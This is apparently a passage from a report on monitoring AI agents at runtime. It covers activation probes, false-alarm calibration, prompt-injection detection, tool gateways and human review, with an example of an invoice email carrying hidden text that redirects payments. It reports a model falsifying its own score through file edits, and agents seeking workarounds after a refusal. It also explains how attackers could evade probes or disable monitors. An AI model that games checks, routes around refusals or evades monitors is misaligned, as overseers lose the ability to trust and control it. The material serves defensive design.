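These are the minimums for setting any threshold, and a company that only just meets them will miss more attacks. With 59 tasks, the threshold has to be the highest safe score. With 100, Gao could use the second highest for a 5% limit on false alarms and the fifth highest for a 10% limit. In one of Gao's tests, which had 69 calibration cases, the threshold for a 5% limit produced false alarms on no more than 1% of safe cases. A lower threshold would probably have caught more attacks.

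The calculation also requires independent tasks, so ten runs on the same invoice don't count as ten tasks. The tasks must come from the same source as those the monitor will check later.

### Gao's four tests

Two of Gao's tests don't involve an agent. In one, the monitor judges whether a message to a language model concerns a high-stakes situation. In the other, it predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before the model writes anything. A third test uses AgentDojo, where the monitor takes its reading just after a Qwen2.5-7B agent reads an injected instruction. The fourth involves an agent that operates customer-management software through a browser.

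For each test, Gao compared a monitor that used only text, one that used only activations, and one that used both. The table shows the share of target cases each monitor caught, with its actual false-alarm rate in brackets.

| Test | Intended limit on false alarms | Text | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 5% | 38% (0.3%) | 50% (1.0%) | 64% (0.7%) |
| High-stakes messages | 10% | 67% (5.0%) | 65% (2.0%) | 74% (2.3%) |
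| Refusals | 5% | 61% (4.7%) | 72% (1.8%) | 72% (2.4%) |
| Refusals | 10% | 74% (11.8%) | 78% (8.7%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | 5% | 5% (2.7%) | 5% (0%) | 3% (0%) |
| AgentDojo | 10% | 58% (20.0%) | 53% (18.7%) | 58% (20.0%) |

On the two tests without an agent, the combined monitors had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 and caught roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the cases. That could be useful, but it is below the 80% that Gao had required for both limits. Gao doesn't claim that 80% is the right standard for everyone.

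The AgentDojo results are much worse. At the stricter setting, the monitors caught one or two cases out of 38. At the looser setting, they raised alarms nearly twice as often as intended. If the calibration and test cases had been alike, there would have been about a 0.2% chance of a false-alarm rate as high as the activation monitor's. Both sets came from the same benchmark and the same model, and differed mainly in the users' tasks. A company's emails could easily change more from month to month than those tasks did between the two sets.

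In the browser test, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao had only 23 independent safe groups for calibration, and even a 10% limit on false alarms requires at least 29. The monitor therefore had no valid threshold and never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention rather than as a zero false-alarm rate, because a monitor that is switched off would also raise no false alarms.

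The AgentDojo figures are not a reliable forecast. Gao ran each case ten times, counting a false alarm if any safe attempt set off the monitor and a catch if any unsafe attempt did. This matches a system that retries its tasks better than an agent that handles each invoice once. When Gao recalculated with a single attempt per case, the text monitor caught 36% of unsafe cases at the 5% setting and the combined monitor caught 14%, but only 14 unsafe cases remained. The main test had 38 unsafe cases, two short of the minimum Gao had set in advance, and covered only one small model and one kind of attack. Gao doesn't conclude that activation monitors fail in general.

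The probe with an AUROC of 0.922 was a secondary version that averaged activations over the whole request. That AUROC measured how well the probe ranked single attempts, whereas the 38 are cases. The main activation probe had a lower AUROC, 0.803 for whole cases, but was the better alarm because it caught two of the 38.

In an exploratory experiment on refusals, Gao trained a probe specifically for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm setting it caught 81% of refusals, up from 78%, with fewer false alarms. A version trained for the 5% setting caught only 57%, down from 72%, so the technique isn't dependable.

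### When unsafe tasks are rare

Nearly half the cases in Gao's AgentDojo test included an unsafe attempt. The rarer such attempts are in a company's real work, the larger the share of alarms that are false.

Suppose a company's agents handle 10,000 tasks a day, of which 10 are unsafe. The monitor catches 90% of the unsafe tasks and raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe ones. That gives 9 true alarms a day and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,990), so only about one alarm in twelve is real. The table adds two variations in which the monitor still catches 90% of the unsafe tasks.

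| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% per step, with ten independent steps | 955 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 1% per task | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.1% per task | 10 | 9 | 47% |

The first row shows the result if the company mistook a per-step rate for a per-task rate. The last row is optimistic, because a threshold high enough to cut false alarms by 90% would usually miss more attacks. Setting that threshold would also take at least 2,995 safe tasks. A company this busy has plenty of those, but it has only 10 unsafe tasks a day and can't be sure which they are, so it would have to stage attacks to measure how many the monitor catches.

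A hundred false alarms may be acceptable. Holding every flagged task is worthwhile if preventing one unsafe action is worth more than about 11 unnecessary holds (100 ÷ 9). Preventing a €48,000 theft is easily worth 11 phone calls to suppliers, provided someone has time for a hundred such calls a day, but preventing a badly worded meeting invitation isn't worth 11 holds.

### Predicting a failure is not preventing it

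The arithmetic so far assumes that acting on a true alarm prevents the harm. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when software acts on accurate predictions, and the results were often bad.

The monitor was a small language model that read the agent's transcript, not its activations, and predicted whether the task would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the monitor put the chance of failure above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the transcript. On a set of research questions, these interventions cut the success rate of an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%. An agent running on GLM-4.7 lost between 0 and 4 percentage points.

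An interruption can rescue a task that would have failed, but it can also ruin one that would have succeeded. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails when left alone, r the share of those failures that interruptions rescue, and d the share of successes that they ruin:

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

Interruptions raise the success rate only when the agent's failure rate, p, is greater than d / (r + d), where r is the share of failures they turn into successes and d is the share of successes they turn into failures. In a pilot of 50 simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d was about 56%, so interruptions would help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. The agent tested failed 89% of the time, and in the full test of 202 tasks, its success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with interruptions.

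On the research questions, Vasudev and colleagues calculated that even perfect knowledge of which tasks would fail could raise the success rate by only 4 to 8 points. One agent's success rate was 57% with no interruptions, 51% with the monitor, and 49% when it was interrupted at random as often as the monitor did. Most of the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps, when an agent often already had the right answer and then abandoned it.

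The finding applies most directly to software that tries to steer the agent. Dong and colleagues' injection warnings had a similar effect, as the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks when it got a warning on every turn. Holding a payment is different because the money stays where it is however the agent reacts. But if the software refuses the payment and lets the agent carry on, the agent may respond as badly as MiniMax-M2.1 did, and a company should test for this in its own pilot.

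Stopping the task avoids the problem of recovery. To save computing time, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, used activation probes to abandon tasks that were going to fail. They tested three small open-weight models on a crafting game and a simulated shop. A probe checked the agent after each of its first six rounds, and the software ended the task if the score was too high.

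The danger is ending a task that would have succeeded, and this risk compounds across the six checks, as false alarms do. If two checks each let through 98% of the good tasks, together they let through between 96% and 98%, depending on whether they stop the same ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore set a target for the whole task, such as letting 90% of good tasks finish, and searched for the combination of six thresholds that saved the most computing while meeting that target.

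When the target was to keep 90% of good tasks running, the method saved up to 60% of generated tokens on the crafting game and up to 55% on the shop. At a 95% target, it saved 45% and 42%. The share of good tasks kept running averaged within 2.4 percentage points of the target. Using the same strictness at every check saved at most 8%, because for some agents the probes were unreliable in the early rounds and much better later. A company monitoring for unsafe actions could use this approach by setting one false-alarm limit for the whole task and allowing most of those false alarms at the steps where the probe is most accurate.

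To certify that their system lets 99% of good tasks continue, Ruan and colleagues need 299 successful tasks that were not used to choose the thresholds, the same number that a 1% false-alarm limit requires. If they have fewer, the system does not stop any tasks.

However, these probes predict that an agent will fail, which is different from predicting that it will do something unsafe. An agent can succeed at an unsafe task, such as diverting a payment for an attacker.

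### What activations add to a transcript monitor

There is a simple argument that activations add nothing. A model computes its activations from its input by fixed arithmetic, so anyone with the whole input and a copy of the model can compute them too. If O is everything the text monitor can see, A the activations and Y what the agent does next, then:

I(Y; A | O) = 0

So once O is known, A adds no information about Y. Any rule for reading activations is also a rule for reading text, though an extremely complicated one, so the best possible text monitor must do at least as well as the best possible probe.

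Gao makes this argument but also replies that nobody has the best possible text monitor. The product of two long numbers contains no information that isn't in the numbers, but it is still useful to be given the product. Similarly, a probe can start from computation the agent's model has already done, while a small text classifier has to learn everything from its labelled examples.

A large language model can do that work by reading the transcript, but it costs more. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking everything with a model as capable as the one it monitors could double the cost. Gao found that saving one layer's activations caused no measurable delay for a single request and a 0.067% delay when the model handled eight at once. Running the probe would add a little more.

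The argument also fails when the text monitor doesn't receive all of the model's input. The transcript might leave out the provider's hidden instructions, or someone might have removed sensitive passages. Sinha considers this one of the main situations where activations are useful.

The best direct comparison at a fixed false-alarm limit comes from Gao's tests, and the results are mixed. In the refusal test with the limit set at 5%, the activation monitor's detection rate was 11 percentage points higher than the text monitor's, and it raised fewer false alarms. Some requests in this test had also appeared in the training data. On the 762 that hadn't, the combined monitor beat the text monitor by 8 points at the 5% limit and by 3 points at the 10% limit.

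For high-stakes messages at the 5% setting, adding activations to text raised detection by 26 points, with a plausible range of 15 to 43. The text monitor was a simple one based on the words in the message, so it was easy to improve on. At the 10% setting, the gain was 8 points and could have been due to chance.

For injected instructions, adding activations to the text monitor changed none of its decisions on the 38 unsafe cases at the 10% setting. The text monitor in this test was stronger because it included predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model. The result fits Sinha's finding that a text classifier predicted commitment about as well as a probe did.

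Ruan and colleagues found a clearer advantage for activations. When 95% of good tasks were allowed to continue, probes on one agent saved 42% of generated tokens, compared with 10% for a monitor based only on the agent's outward behaviour. But that monitor used just five measures, such as how much the agent had written and how often it had met an error message, and didn't analyse the content of the agent's writing.

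None of these comparisons included a leading language model reading the full transcript, which is what a company would most likely use instead of a probe. Activation probes have done best against text monitors that use little compute, at strict false-alarm limits. This makes probes a good candidate to run on every step as the first stage of a cascade like the one Kramár and colleagues tested.

### After a model update

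A probe is trained on the activations of one version of a model. When the provider releases a new version, the activations change, and a probe that hasn't been retrained may no longer work.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how updates to two open-weight models affected probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests among safe ones that resemble them. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of the combinations tested. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of combinations and made about one probe in seven unusable, with an AUROC below 0.70.

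Probes for personal information did worst, with large drops in 57% of combinations across all the updates, compared with 8% for the most stable kind. This may be partly because some of the updates specifically retrained how the models handle personal information. A company that fine-tunes a model to be more careful with customer data could therefore damage the probe it uses to detect leaks.

The information usually survives in the new model's activations, but in a different form. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the performance they had lost. Duan also tested a repair that needs no new labels. He ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions, worked out how to convert the new activations into the old form, and applied the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 stale probes in the test.

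*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tries to avoid the problem by changing the probe's input. Each activation is described by how much it resembles the activations of several hundred fixed examples, called anchors. Another model can process the same anchors, so a probe can be used on that model without retraining. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC above chance, and they also degraded less than ordinary probes after updates. The method can still fail on a particular model or task, even when the model's activations contain the relevant information.

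These repairs mostly concern ranking, and a probe can keep its ranking while its threshold stops working. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but more safe prompts score above the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested for this problem using real updates to public models. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and in ten of 18 tests the false-alarm rate at least doubled after the update. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

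At a false-alarm rate of 15.12%, the company with 10,000 tasks a day would go from about 100 false alarms a day to about 1,500, which it would notice. In one of Shire and Kim's tests, the rate instead fell by half or more, and a drop in alarms is much easier to overlook.

To fix the threshold, the company keeps the harmless prompts it used to set it, runs them through the new version and sets the threshold again. This requires no new labels, and in the nine tests of the study's first phase it brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Duan's kind of repair isn't a substitute, because it often left the false-alarm rate well away from its target even when the ranking was sound.

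The company also needs a stored set of unsafe examples to run through every new version of the model, including quantized ones, because harmless prompts can't show whether the monitor still catches attacks.

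## How would a signal change what an agent may do?

The software that carries out the agent's tool calls can hold a payment based on a score from the model's server only if it receives the score and has a rule for what to do with it.

### From the score to the payment

Suppose the provider of the invoice agent's model runs a probe and has agreed to send the results to the company. The company puts a tool gateway between the agent and the company's other systems. The gateway is a program that receives every tool call, and no call can be carried out except through it. The steps below are a sketch based on ordinary security practice, not a description of an existing product.

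1. The agent finishes writing a call that changes the supplier's account number. The probe on the model server gives it a score of 0.91.
2. The server puts the score in a short message called an event, along with the time, the task, the versions of the model and probe, and a fingerprint of the tool call. It then signs the event.
3. The gateway checks the signature and passes the event to the policy decision point, which also looks at the tool, the supplier and the company's rules. It decides to hold the call.
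4. The gateway, as the enforcement point, keeps the call in a queue and tells the agent that the change is pending.

A digital signature lets the gateway confirm that the event came from the provider's server and that nobody altered it on the way. Without one, an attacker who got into the agent's software could send a false low score. The fingerprint, a short code computed from the text of the call, changes if even one digit of the account number changes, so an attacker can't get a low score for a harmless call and then swap in another account. Neither protects against a mistaken score from the probe, because the server can sign that score too.

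The gateway must also hold the payment system's passwords, and the agent must not have them. An agent that can open a browser already logged in to the bank can bypass the gateway, whatever the probe's score.

### Stopping the next token or holding the call

Whoever runs the model can also stop it mid-sentence, but has very little time to do so. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a monitor that reads activations. Mistral-7B took 31.8 milliseconds to produce each token on a single graphics card, and the monitor added 0.21 milliseconds, less than 1%.

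To stop the next token, a system must compute a score, make a decision and act on it in about 32 milliseconds. A round trip to a deployer's server could easily take longer. Even a monitor on the same machine may be slightly late. GAVEL's monitor, for example, reads tokens in groups of five.

This speed matters when the text itself is harmful, because a chatbot's words often reach the reader as the model writes them. Booth (2026) reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses probes as guardrails to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Anthropic's design classifies the model's answer together with the user's input.

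Stopping an agent partway through writing a tool call has little advantage over waiting for the full call. A half-written payment request does nothing, and the gateway can hold the finished request. Stopping early saves some computing time but leaves the agent with a broken call, and Vasudev and colleagues found that interruptions can make agents do worse.

A deployer has much more time. At Mistral-7B's speed, the 1,432 tokens of reasoning typical of Jia and colleagues' banking tasks would take about 46 seconds, and a 100-token tool call would take another 3. GAVEL's monitor would add about a third of a second in total. These figures exclude the time needed to sign, send and check the event, which a company would have to measure on its own systems.

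The gateway needs a deadline for the event to arrive. An event that arrives an hour late can still stop a payment if the company pays suppliers in a single batch each evening, but if the payment goes out immediately, an event that is one second late can only be logged.

Getting activations out of a large model quickly enough takes some engineering. The fast server that Yeats and colleagues used, for instance, exposed only the last layer's activations. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes a modified inference server (the software that runs a model for its users). Goodfire used it to collect 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters.

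The same modification let Goodfire steer the model in the middle of its reasoning, which means changing its activations so that it behaves differently. A company could also respond to an alarm by steering the agent, but only if it runs the model. Suppressing the pattern that a probe reads may lower the score even if the agent's behavior has not changed, so the company would need another check before releasing the call.

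### How GAVEL turns activations into rules

A single probe for "fraud" or "hate speech" is of little use for writing a company's policy because the category is too broad and the score comes without a reason. Rozenfeld and colleagues give the example of a detector trained on hate speech that flags harmless discussions of ethnic cultures. GAVEL (Governance via Activation-based Verification and Extensible Logic) breaks such categories into smaller parts that a company can combine in its own rules.

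The parts are called cognitive elements. Each is something the model is doing or a topic it is dealing with, such as making a threat or handling personal information. Seven of the paper's 23 elements are directives to the user, such as to click on something or send money. The others cover the model's task, its behaviour and the topic.

To build a detector for "making a threat", the researchers collect hundreds of short threatening texts. They ask the model to think about making threats while it revises each text, and save its activations as it writes. This worked better than just feeding the texts to the model. At several neighbouring layers, the detector uses the output of attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens. In one comparison, detectors using attention output caught 95.5% of cases on average, compared with 82.3% for detectors using another part of each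 layer.

A small neural network learns to recognise all 23 elements at once. For every token, it gives each element a probability. The software then keeps a list of the elements that have appeared so far and checks it against rules built with AND, OR and NOT.

| Misuse | Elements that set off the rule |
|---|---|
| Phishing | Creating content AND (telling someone to click or enter something OR telling someone to provide something OR personal information) |
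| Tax scam | Threatening AND taxation |
| Election propaganda | Creating content AND electoral politics |
| Online-shopping scam | Personal information AND payment tools AND any of the seven directives |

Combining elements with AND reduces false alarms but misses more of the conversations the rule should catch. Suppose the detector finds each of two elements in 95% of the conversations that contain it, and wrongly finds each in 10% of those that don't. If the errors are independent, a rule that requires both elements catches 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the conversations it should. It raises a false alarm in only 1% of conversations that contain neither element. Combining elements with OR misses fewer conversations but raises more false alarms, because a false detection of any one element is enough to trigger the rule.

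A rule can also give the wrong result when every element is detected correctly. A chatbot might help with a tax return and later, in the same conversation, help write a threatening speech for a character in a novel. Both elements of the tax-scam rule would be present, but there would be no scam. An ordinary payment reminder from a company's accounts department could trigger the online-shopping rule, because it contains personal information, mentions a means of payment and tells the customer to send money.

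When a rule fires, GAVEL can stop the model, replace its answer with a prepared one or steer its activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only detection, because they consider these interventions well established.

### What GAVEL caught and missed

The researchers tested nine kinds of misuse, including the four in the table. For each, they had GPT-4.1 write 150 conversations that contained the misuse and 500 harmless ones on closely related topics. They set aside 50 of the 150 to choose the detector's thresholds. The figures below are averages for Mistral-7B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful conversations caught and the share of harmless ones let through.

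| Monitor | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Activation classifier trained on whole categories | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Llama Guard 4, which reads text | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool, which reads text | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The second row is the most useful comparison because that classifier also reads activations but doesn't divide the categories into elements. Dividing them seems to remove most of the false alarms. GAVEL's false-alarm rate was at most 2% in each of the nine categories.

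GAVEL did worse on conversations that weren't written for the test. It raised false alarms on 0.8% of one collection of ordinary dialogues and on 8.8% of another, UltraChat. The 8.8% rate is high for a monitor that can stop an agent, although Rozenfeld and colleagues describe GAVEL's false alarms on natural conversations as minimal. At that rate, a company whose agents handle 10,000 tasks a day would get about 880 false alarms a day.

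The difference has two likely causes, though the paper tests neither. GPT-4.1 wrote both the detector's training texts and the test conversations, so they may share a style that real conversations lack. The rules also usually apply to the entire conversation, so a long one that changes topic often can come to contain the elements of some rule by accident.

GAVEL's long memory is also an advantage. GPT-4, used as a judge and told what to look for, did as well as GAVEL on plain conversations. When the researchers mixed harmless chatter in with the harmful parts, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% for conversations that encouraged delusions and 15% for election propaganda, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% in every category. In another test, a model slipped advertising for itself into medical advice. GAVEL caught 73% of cases and GPT-4 caught 24%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a current model might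 do much better.

Trained only on English texts, GAVEL also caught 95% of phishing conversations in Spanish and 86% in Mandarin. The same texts and rules worked on three other small open-weight models after the researchers trained a new detector for each. They didn't test attackers who try to cause harm without setting off the elements, and leave this for later work.

None of these tests involved an agent using tools. A rule for the invoice agent might hold a call if the agent is both changing bank details and following an instruction from a document. The gateway can check the first condition in the tool call itself, with no chance of a misreading, so only the second needs activations. Using activations only for what the call doesn't show should make rules more dependable than if all their conditions were inferred, though nobody has measured by how much.

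### Sharing rules as security teams do

GAVEL is modeled on intrusion detection. The program Snort checks network traffic against rules describing known attacks, and YARA does something similar for files that may contain malware. Security teams publish such rules, so other teams can look for attacks they have never encountered.

GAVEL's presenters made this comparison at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference, according to SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026), a short report based on Dark Reading's coverage. Their aim is an open collection of elements and rules that anyone can use or improve. SC Media adds that GAVEL is still a research project.

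The comparison holds for writing and reading rules. One company can publish its rule for tax scams, and another can see at once what it covers. When the rule fires, people can see which rule it was and which tokens triggered it. Rozenfeld and colleagues have also released a tool that writes new elements, training texts and rules from a description of the problem. Rules made this way caught 97% of the political-risk examples in an outside test set.

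The comparison with Snort is weaker on reliability. Two companies running the same Snort rule on the same traffic get the same result, but if they use the same GAVEL rule on different models, they have to train separate detectors, and "threatening" may be easy to detect in one model and hard in the other. So each company would have to measure its own false-alarm rate, and measure it again after every model update.

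### Goodfire's monitors

According to press reports, Goodfire has offered its monitors since October 2026 on Baseten, a platform that runs models for other companies, and an alarm can lead to a log entry, human review or a refusal. The monitor therefore runs on the same server as the model.

The main commercial argument is cost. Goodfire says that having a second language model judge each output is slow and prohibitively expensive. It mentions Anthropic's investigation of its own cybersecurity incidents, which covered 481 million transcripts.

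The press reports give two pairs of detection and false-alarm rates, 93% with 5.5% and 94% with 8.7%, both from Goodfire itself. The pairs are comparable only if they come from the same tasks and count alarms in the same way. If both count alarms per whole task, the company with 10,000 tasks a day, 10 of them unsafe, would get about 550 false alarms a day with the first pair and 870 with the second. Those 320 extra false alarms a day would come with one more unsafe task caught every ten days. Either rate would be tolerable if an alarm only added a log entry, but refusing hundreds of legitimate requests a day would be a serious problem.

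### A decision table for the invoice agent

The right response to a score depends on what the agent is trying to do. In this table, "restrict" means allowing a reduced form of the action, "hold" means waiting for a person, and "stop" means refusing the action and ending the task. The alarms come from separate exposure and commitment monitors.

| Action the agent requests | No alarm | Exposure alarm only | Commitment alarm | No score arrives |
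|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a supplier's record | Allow | Allow | Restrict to the supplier on the invoice | Allow |
| Pay €200 to an account unchanged for a year | Allow | Allow | Hold | Allow |
| Pay €48,000 to an account unchanged for a year | Allow | Restrict: put it in the evening batch | Hold | Hold |
| Change a supplier's phone number | Allow | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Change a supplier's bank account | Hold | Hold | Stop | Hold |
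| Pay an account changed during the same task | Hold | Hold | Stop | Hold |

The actions and responses in the table are examples, and a company with different suppliers would choose differently. The table includes the phone number because the clerk checks a change of bank details by phoning the supplier. An attacker who got the agent to change the number first could answer the clerk's call. Most systems would treat the new number as harmless because changing it is easy to undo and costs nothing.

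In the invoice attack, the white text might set off the exposure alarm when the agent reads the email. The agent then asks to change the bank account. The gateway holds this request with or without an alarm, because a person must approve every change of bank account. If the commitment alarm also fires, the gateway ends the task, so the agent never requests a payment.

The signal makes little difference to the most dangerous actions, because a fixed rule already holds them, or to the least dangerous, because the company would allow most of those anyway. It matters most for large payments to familiar accounts and small changes that could make later fraud easier, because holding all of these would take too much of the clerk's time and allowing all of them would be careless.

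An alarm also has to outlast the step that caused it. If the agent reads the email on Monday and pays the invoice on Friday in a new task, the gateway will treat that task as clean unless it has kept the alarm. The simplest solution is to mark the supplier's record as well as the task, so that the gateway takes the alarm into account for any later action on the record.

### When no score arrives

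The last column of the table covers cases where there is no usable signal. The monitoring server may be down, or the event may be late or have a bad signature. The provider may have moved the agent to a model for which it has no probe. Some traffic may skip the probes by design, as NDTV Profit reported of the internal traffic of OpenAI's coding agent.

The gateway can detect a missing score only if every tool call is supposed to produce one. If the provider sends events only when something looks wrong, a broken monitor and a safe agent look identical. The server should therefore send an event for every tool call, including those with low scores. It should also be able to report that a probe has no valid threshold, as was the case in Gao's browser test.

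Allowing actions when the score is missing gives an attacker a reason to make it go missing, for example by overloading the server that computes it. But if every action is held, a short failure would stop the whole accounts department, and someone who only wanted to cause trouble could do it by disabling the monitor. A single setting for every action is therefore a poor choice, so the table lets the €200 payment go ahead without a score and holds the €48,000 one.

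An attacker who had disabled the monitor could request 300 payments of €200, so the permission to pay without a score needs a total limit as well. A limit of €2,000 a day would cap what the company could lose through this permission on each day of an outage.

### Can a low score relax a rule?

Every alarm in the table makes the response stricter or leaves it unchanged. A company might be tempted to also loosen its checks when the probe's score is low, and let the agent change bank accounts without a phone call.

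Suppose the company handles 1,000 changes of bank details a year, five of them fraudulent and worth €48,000 each. The probe catches 90% of the frauds and raises false alarms on 1% of honest changes. Skipping the phone call whenever the score is low saves about 985 calls a year, but it lets through one fraud every two years on average, which costs €24,000 a year. The company therefore loses about €24 to fraud for each call it skips, which is probably more than the call would have cost.

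The actual result is likely to be worse, because the 90% comes from attacks by people who weren't trying to get a low score. Once a low score can lead to a payment, attackers have a reason to rewrite their emails until they get one. If the score can only add restrictions, an attacker who evades the probe still faces the phone call, just as they would have without the probe.

A strict rule still isn't completely safe, because people may come to rely on the probe and make their phone calls less carefully. That would relax the rule without anyone writing the change down.

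A low score could reasonably relax a rule for low-stakes, reversible actions. A company that has a person approve every change to a supplier's postal address could let the low-scoring ones through and check a random sample of them afterwards. Without the sample, nobody would find out how often the probe was missing something. But a low score should never relax the rules for a high-stakes action that the company can't undo.

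### The argument for fixed permissions

The company may not need signals if it can limit the agent's powers so that a successful attack does little damage. A rule that the agent can't pay an account whose details came from an email needs no threshold, has no detection rate for an attacker to reduce, and works on a closed model whose activations the company will never see. *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring*, a LessWrong post that argues for reading activations, acknowledges that the software running agents can already check tools, permissions and context, and block dangerous actions.

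*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach with CaMeL, a system that uses two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second extracts values from untrusted material, such as emails, but can't use tools. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the company's policies before every tool call.

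For the invoice, the program would find the amount and the supplier's name in the email, look up the account on file and request the payment. It would contain no step for changing a supplier's record. The white text might completely fool the second model, but the model couldn't add that step. If it returned a new account number instead of another value, the software would know that the number came from an email and could refuse to pay it. Stopping the attack therefore doesn't require anyone to know whether the agent recognised the trick.

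This is a much stronger guarantee than any probe studied so far can give, and it would be hard to justify starting with anything else for the invoice agent.

 

The guarantee covers only what the policies cover. The invoice amount has to come from the email, so the white text could still get the second model to return €84,000 for a €48,000 invoice. The agent has permission to pay the supplier, and the money would go to the account on file, so a dishonest supplier could profit. Adding a fixed rule that compares the amount with the purchase order would catch this, but only if the company has a purchase order for everything it buys.

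Some harm comes from actions the agent is permitted to take, so checking permissions can't prevent it. In the Claude Opus 4.6 audit, the model was allowed to edit files and used that permission to falsify its score. A coding agent needs permission to write code, and no list of permissions can separate sound code from subtly sabotaged code. CaMeL also depends on planning the work before reading untrusted material. This is possible for paying an invoice but much harder for tracking down a bug, where each step depends on the result of the last one.

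Signals have the most to add in this kind of work if they show something that the tool call doesn't, but they may not. *Rogue AI agents* reports that the internal features associated with risky tool calls included ones for password changes, account permissions and security settings. A gateway can detect most of those from the call itself.

Fixed permissions also cap losses, which a probe can't do. If the agent can pay out at most €60,000 a day, fraud can't cost more than that in a day, even if every monitor fails. Without a cap on payments, a probe that catches 90% of frauds still lets the attacker choose the size of the other 10%. The same probe used alongside a cap can reduce the losses that the cap allows.

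## When should a person decide, and on what evidence?

A person should decide when a wrong action would do serious harm and the person can find out something that the software can't. The change of bank details in the invoice example meets both conditions, because the money could go to the wrong account and the clerk can phone the supplier to check. But a clerk can still approve an unsafe payment. In recent experiments, people supervising agents let through between a quarter and more than four-fifths of the unsafe actions they reviewed.

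### What a held action needs

Companies that make agent platforms have arrived at similar designs for asking a person to decide, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The agent pauses before a consequential action, presents information about it, and continues only after someone makes an explicit decision, which the system records. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers two versions, one in which the person confirms the action and one in which they take over and can change its details. A clerk reviewing an invoice payment, for example, might need to change the destination to the account on file.

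Someone also has to decide in advance how long the action can wait and what happens if nobody answers. Suppose the gateway holds the account change at 10 a.m. and the day's payments go out at 5 p.m. A 4 p.m. deadline gives the clerk time to reach the supplier. If the clerk doesn't answer by then, the old account number should stay in place and the invoice should go unpaid. Paying a day late costs very little compared with losing €48,000. If silence counted as approval, an attacker could send the email shortly before the office closed.

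Refusing an agent's request when nobody answers isn't always the safer default. If an agent asks to lock an employee's account because someone seems to have stolen the password, the software should probably allow it, since the company can unlock the account later.

The request should go to a named clerk with a named deputy, because people who share a mailbox can each assume that someone else will handle it. The clerk needs the authority to refuse a payment even when a manager wants it made today. It also helps if the clerk isn't the person who gave the agent the task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to judge an agent's safety while using it to get their own work done.

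An approval should release only the call the clerk saw, with the same account number, and it should expire. A refusal needs more care. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for other ways to do the job after a refusal. The invoice agent might create a second record for the same supplier, with the new account number. The gateway should therefore block the original call and also mark the supplier and the email as suspect.

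If the company uses the clerk's decisions to improve the monitor, it should use only those where the clerk confirmed the facts, for instance by phoning. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A hundred quick approvals don't show that the actions were safe or give the software permission to stop asking for approval.

### Eleven hours of alarms a day

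The company with 10,000 tasks a day gets about 109 alarms, of which 9 are real. At six minutes each, reviewing them all takes about 11 hours. One clerk can review 80 in an eight-hour day, so the other 29 get the default outcome.

Six minutes is an assumption that allows time to read the email and sometimes make a call. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm checked a web-browsing agent's answers. They took just under four minutes per answer, which would cut the 11 hours to about 7, but they judged only about three-quarters correctly.

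Whether the company counts false alarms per step or per task matters more than a difference of a couple of minutes per review. In the first three rows of this table, the monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate at each of a task's ten steps. In the last two, the rate is 1% for the whole task.

| What the clerk reviews | Reviews a day | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every alarm at every step | 1,008 | 101 |
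| One case per task, if false alarms are independent | 964 | 96 |
| One case per task, if a flagged safe task averages five alarms | 209 | 21 |
| One case per task, with the threshold set for whole tasks | 109 | 11 |
| The same, but only for actions the company can't undo | 28 | 3 |

Grouping alarms by task helps a lot when something like an oddly worded email sets off the monitor repeatedly during one task, but it helps little when alarms are independent, because few tasks then have more than one.

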